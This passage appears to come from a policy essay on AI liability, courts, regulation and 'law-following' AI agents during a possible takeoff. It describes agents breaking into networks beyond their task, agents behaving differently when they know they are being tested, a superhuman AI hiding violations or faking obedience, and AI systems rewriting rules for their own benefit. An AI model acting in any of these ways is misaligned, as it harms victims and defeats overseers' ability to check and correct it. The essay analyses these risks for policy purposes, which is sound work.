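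Pre-emption could still be worthwhile if the federal law were strong enough. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block an unsafe model. Officials could act without an injured plaintiff, which every state liability law requires. This blocking power might be more useful than fifty state liability statutes for governing the few companies that could start a takeoff, provided officials learned of the danger in time.

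### Ball's case for contracts

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, fears the courts will do too much. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, written before the agent incidents of 2026, he quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on takeoff: "before it is a real problem, the real problem will be in the courts." Nadella thinks no society will let someone avoid responsibility by blaming an AI.

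Ball argues that software has driven American growth for two decades while facing very few tort claims. Plaintiffs struggle to show that code caused physical harm, there is no agreed standard for careful programming, and user agreements disclaim responsibility. He notes that vaccines, rocket launches and social media also received legal protection. He thinks innovation could stall if courts removed software's protection. His examples show that successful technologies have often faced limited liability, but not that they would have failed without that protection.

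He doesn't want to defend the present situation for AI, though. Judges created much of strict product liability without a legislative vote, and they could extend it to AI in the same way. He considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for limited liability, or they could earn protection by following industry best practices. Under the second, a company could ignore the practices and risk being held liable in court.

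His more original idea is to let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk. A developer's AI might offer a florist generous compensation for mistakes but ask a hospital to bear more of the risk. Lawmakers would set minimum terms and shield participating developers from tort claims. Such contracts could change within minutes as a model improved, so they would keep up with a takeoff far better than statutes.

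One of Ball's readers objected that the hardest cases involve an injured stranger who has no contract with anyone. Harrow is in that situation. Ball would let contracts include compensation for bystanders, but Harrow would have no say in the amount and would lose its right to sue Northgate. Europe's directive will now provide some evidence on Ball's fear of strict liability, but it leaves out business losses, so it is much narrower than what he worries about.

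Ball also excludes catastrophic risks from the plan. He thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs. He suggests addressing these risks through technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. He and Weil disagree sharply about ordinary accidents, but both think ordinary damages would do too little to prevent a catastrophe.

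### Faster courts and regulators

A court can move much faster than the federal median if it gives one case priority. When Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in 2022, the company sued on 12 July in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in disputes about companies and sits without a jury. A week later the judge scheduled a trial for October. Musk completed the purchase without a trial.

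A specialised AI court with similar powers could probably decide within months whether Northgate had to stop an experiment. It would help less with punitive damages, because Americans generally have a right to a jury when they sue for damages. The court could also act only if someone outside Northgate knew about the experiment.

AI might speed up ordinary courts too, but in *AI Policy and the Legal System*, Justin Curl of Harvard Law School identifies three obstacles: licensing rules restrict who can offer legal services, opponents use the same tools against each other, and people still need time to read and decide. Suppose lawyers' work takes 12 of the 34 months before a typical federal trial, and waiting for the judge and everyone else takes the other 22. If AI made the lawyers ten times as fast, the wait for trial would still be about 23 months. If both sides used the saved time to file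 more documents, the judge might need longer than before.

Curl suggests making litigation less adversarial, paying for more judges and using arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker. More judges would shorten the wait, though appointing them also takes time. Arbitration can be quick, but both sides have to agree to it, and Harrow had no agreement with Northgate. Most arbitration is also private, so other companies would learn little from a fast decision.

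Judges could instead let AI do some of the deciding. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, notes that some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. He cites an experiment in which Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave a 2024 OpenAI model a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy influenced the human judges. Kolt also cites a paper in which Jonathan Choi calls off-the-shelf models unreliable judges. The war crimes experiment tested how a model decides a finished case and did not measure how much time a court could save.

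Regulators could use AI to write rules faster. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023 and that the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning to draft regulations with it. But after drafting a rule, an American agency usually still has to publish the proposal, invite comments and answer them, and companies can then challenge the rule in court. Congress could shorten these steps for AI emergencies, but the public would then have less chance to catch mistakes.

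Making rules faster can also undermine the law it is meant to improve. Kolt warns that if AI systems rewrote rules at superhuman speed, people might not know what the law was on a given day, or be able to obey it. Courts and agencies would probably rely on a handful of models, so one flaw or bias could affect many decisions. A judge might use Northgate's model to summarise the evidence against Northgate. A court that relied on AI would need a system from a different developer and some way to check its work.

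### AI agents that obey the law

A law-following agent would not have broken into Harrow's network, because unauthorised access to a computer is a crime. Harrow would not have needed to sue, and the safeguard would have worked as quickly as the agent did.

Many laws were written for human defendants. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Lawmakers could write new tests for AI, such as whether it took the care expected of a "reasonable robot". A simpler approach is to design agents not to do anything that would be illegal if a person did it, which avoids having to decide whether software has intentions.

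Developers could try to make AI agents obey the law by threatening them with punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested studying law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about consequences. An AI might face losing its assets or its permission to operate. Kolt sees three difficulties: developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and an AI may not care about the punishments that deter humans.

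The alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that many people follow rules because they accept them as standards, even when nobody is watching. An agent with this attitude would respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. The security expert Bruce Schneier has imagined telling an AI that knows every financial regulation to make as much money as it legally can. He expects it to find loopholes that people might never notice. Punishment wouldn't stop the AI, because it would have broken no law.

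Researchers have made some progress with today's agents. They test whether agents commit insider trading, fraud or copyright infringement. Kolt, citing unpublished work from his own laboratory, reports that telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes helps. But agents often know when someone is testing them and behave differently, and a superhuman agent could hide its violations. Teaching an agent its limits is also not enough, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task.

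Developers could also give the law more weight in the documents that guide their models. When Kolt wrote, obeying the law was not among the absolute rules in the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. Dario Amodei has said governments could in principle require every model's constitution to begin with a section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests this section could be the law.

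Law-following AI, if it worked, would address failures that courts cannot. It would restrain an AI agent inside a company or a secret government project, and even one too powerful for anyone to punish. It is least dependable in that last case, because the AI would have to obey willingly when it could safely refuse. Training an AI to do this, and checking that the training worked, is much the same unsolved problem as making AI safe in general. Training an AI to follow written law may be easier than training it to share human values, since the law is public and courts have interpreted it for centuries, but the AI could fake either one just as easily.

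An AI agent that obeys every law could still take part in a dangerous takeoff. If no law forbids Northgate from having its agents design better agents, a law-abiding agent will help. Billions of lawful decisions by AI agents could also add up to serious damage, even if each did little harm alone. Legislatures would therefore still have to decide in advance what AI research to forbid or restrict.

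### When AI systems use and write the law

AI agents already affect the law in practice when they obey or break it, even though they are not legal persons. Kolt expects them to use it as well. An agent that does market research for a start-up might buy data under a contract, and if the seller failed to deliver, the agent might have reason to sue. It couldn't sue in its own name today, but it could ask a person to act for it. Several websites already let AI agents hire people.

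His third stage, in which AI systems make and enforce the law, is the most serious for a takeoff because law-following AI provides little control if the AI can rewrite the law. An AI that helped draft financial rules, for example, could make them more lenient for AI agents. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to Claude's constitution, so a model has already helped write the standards that guide it, although at its developer's invitation.

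AI could also enforce laws more thoroughly than any police force. Regulators might use it to monitor every experiment at Northgate, which would solve much of the problem of secret research. But a company or government that controlled the enforcement systems could punish every minor offence and silence its critics before they reached a court. If people lost control of those systems, the AI would decide which laws to enforce.

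Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs contract and property rights looks riskier in this light. Kolt points out that corporations used their legal status to shape the law in their favour, sometimes at the public's expense, and thinks AIs with rights might do the same. Even if AIs kept shared laws for dealing with one another, as Hanson hoped, they could amend the parts that protect people.

Important decisions could pass to AI systems without any AI breaking a rule. People could go on voting, suing and signing contracts while the law became too complicated for anyone but those systems to understand. Kolt wants researchers to work on protecting human agency in the legal system as well as on making AI obey the law. In a slow takeoff, voters and judges might notice they were losing influence and take some of it back, but in a fast one, a legislature would have to decide which legal powers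 to reserve for humans before seeing what AI would do with them.
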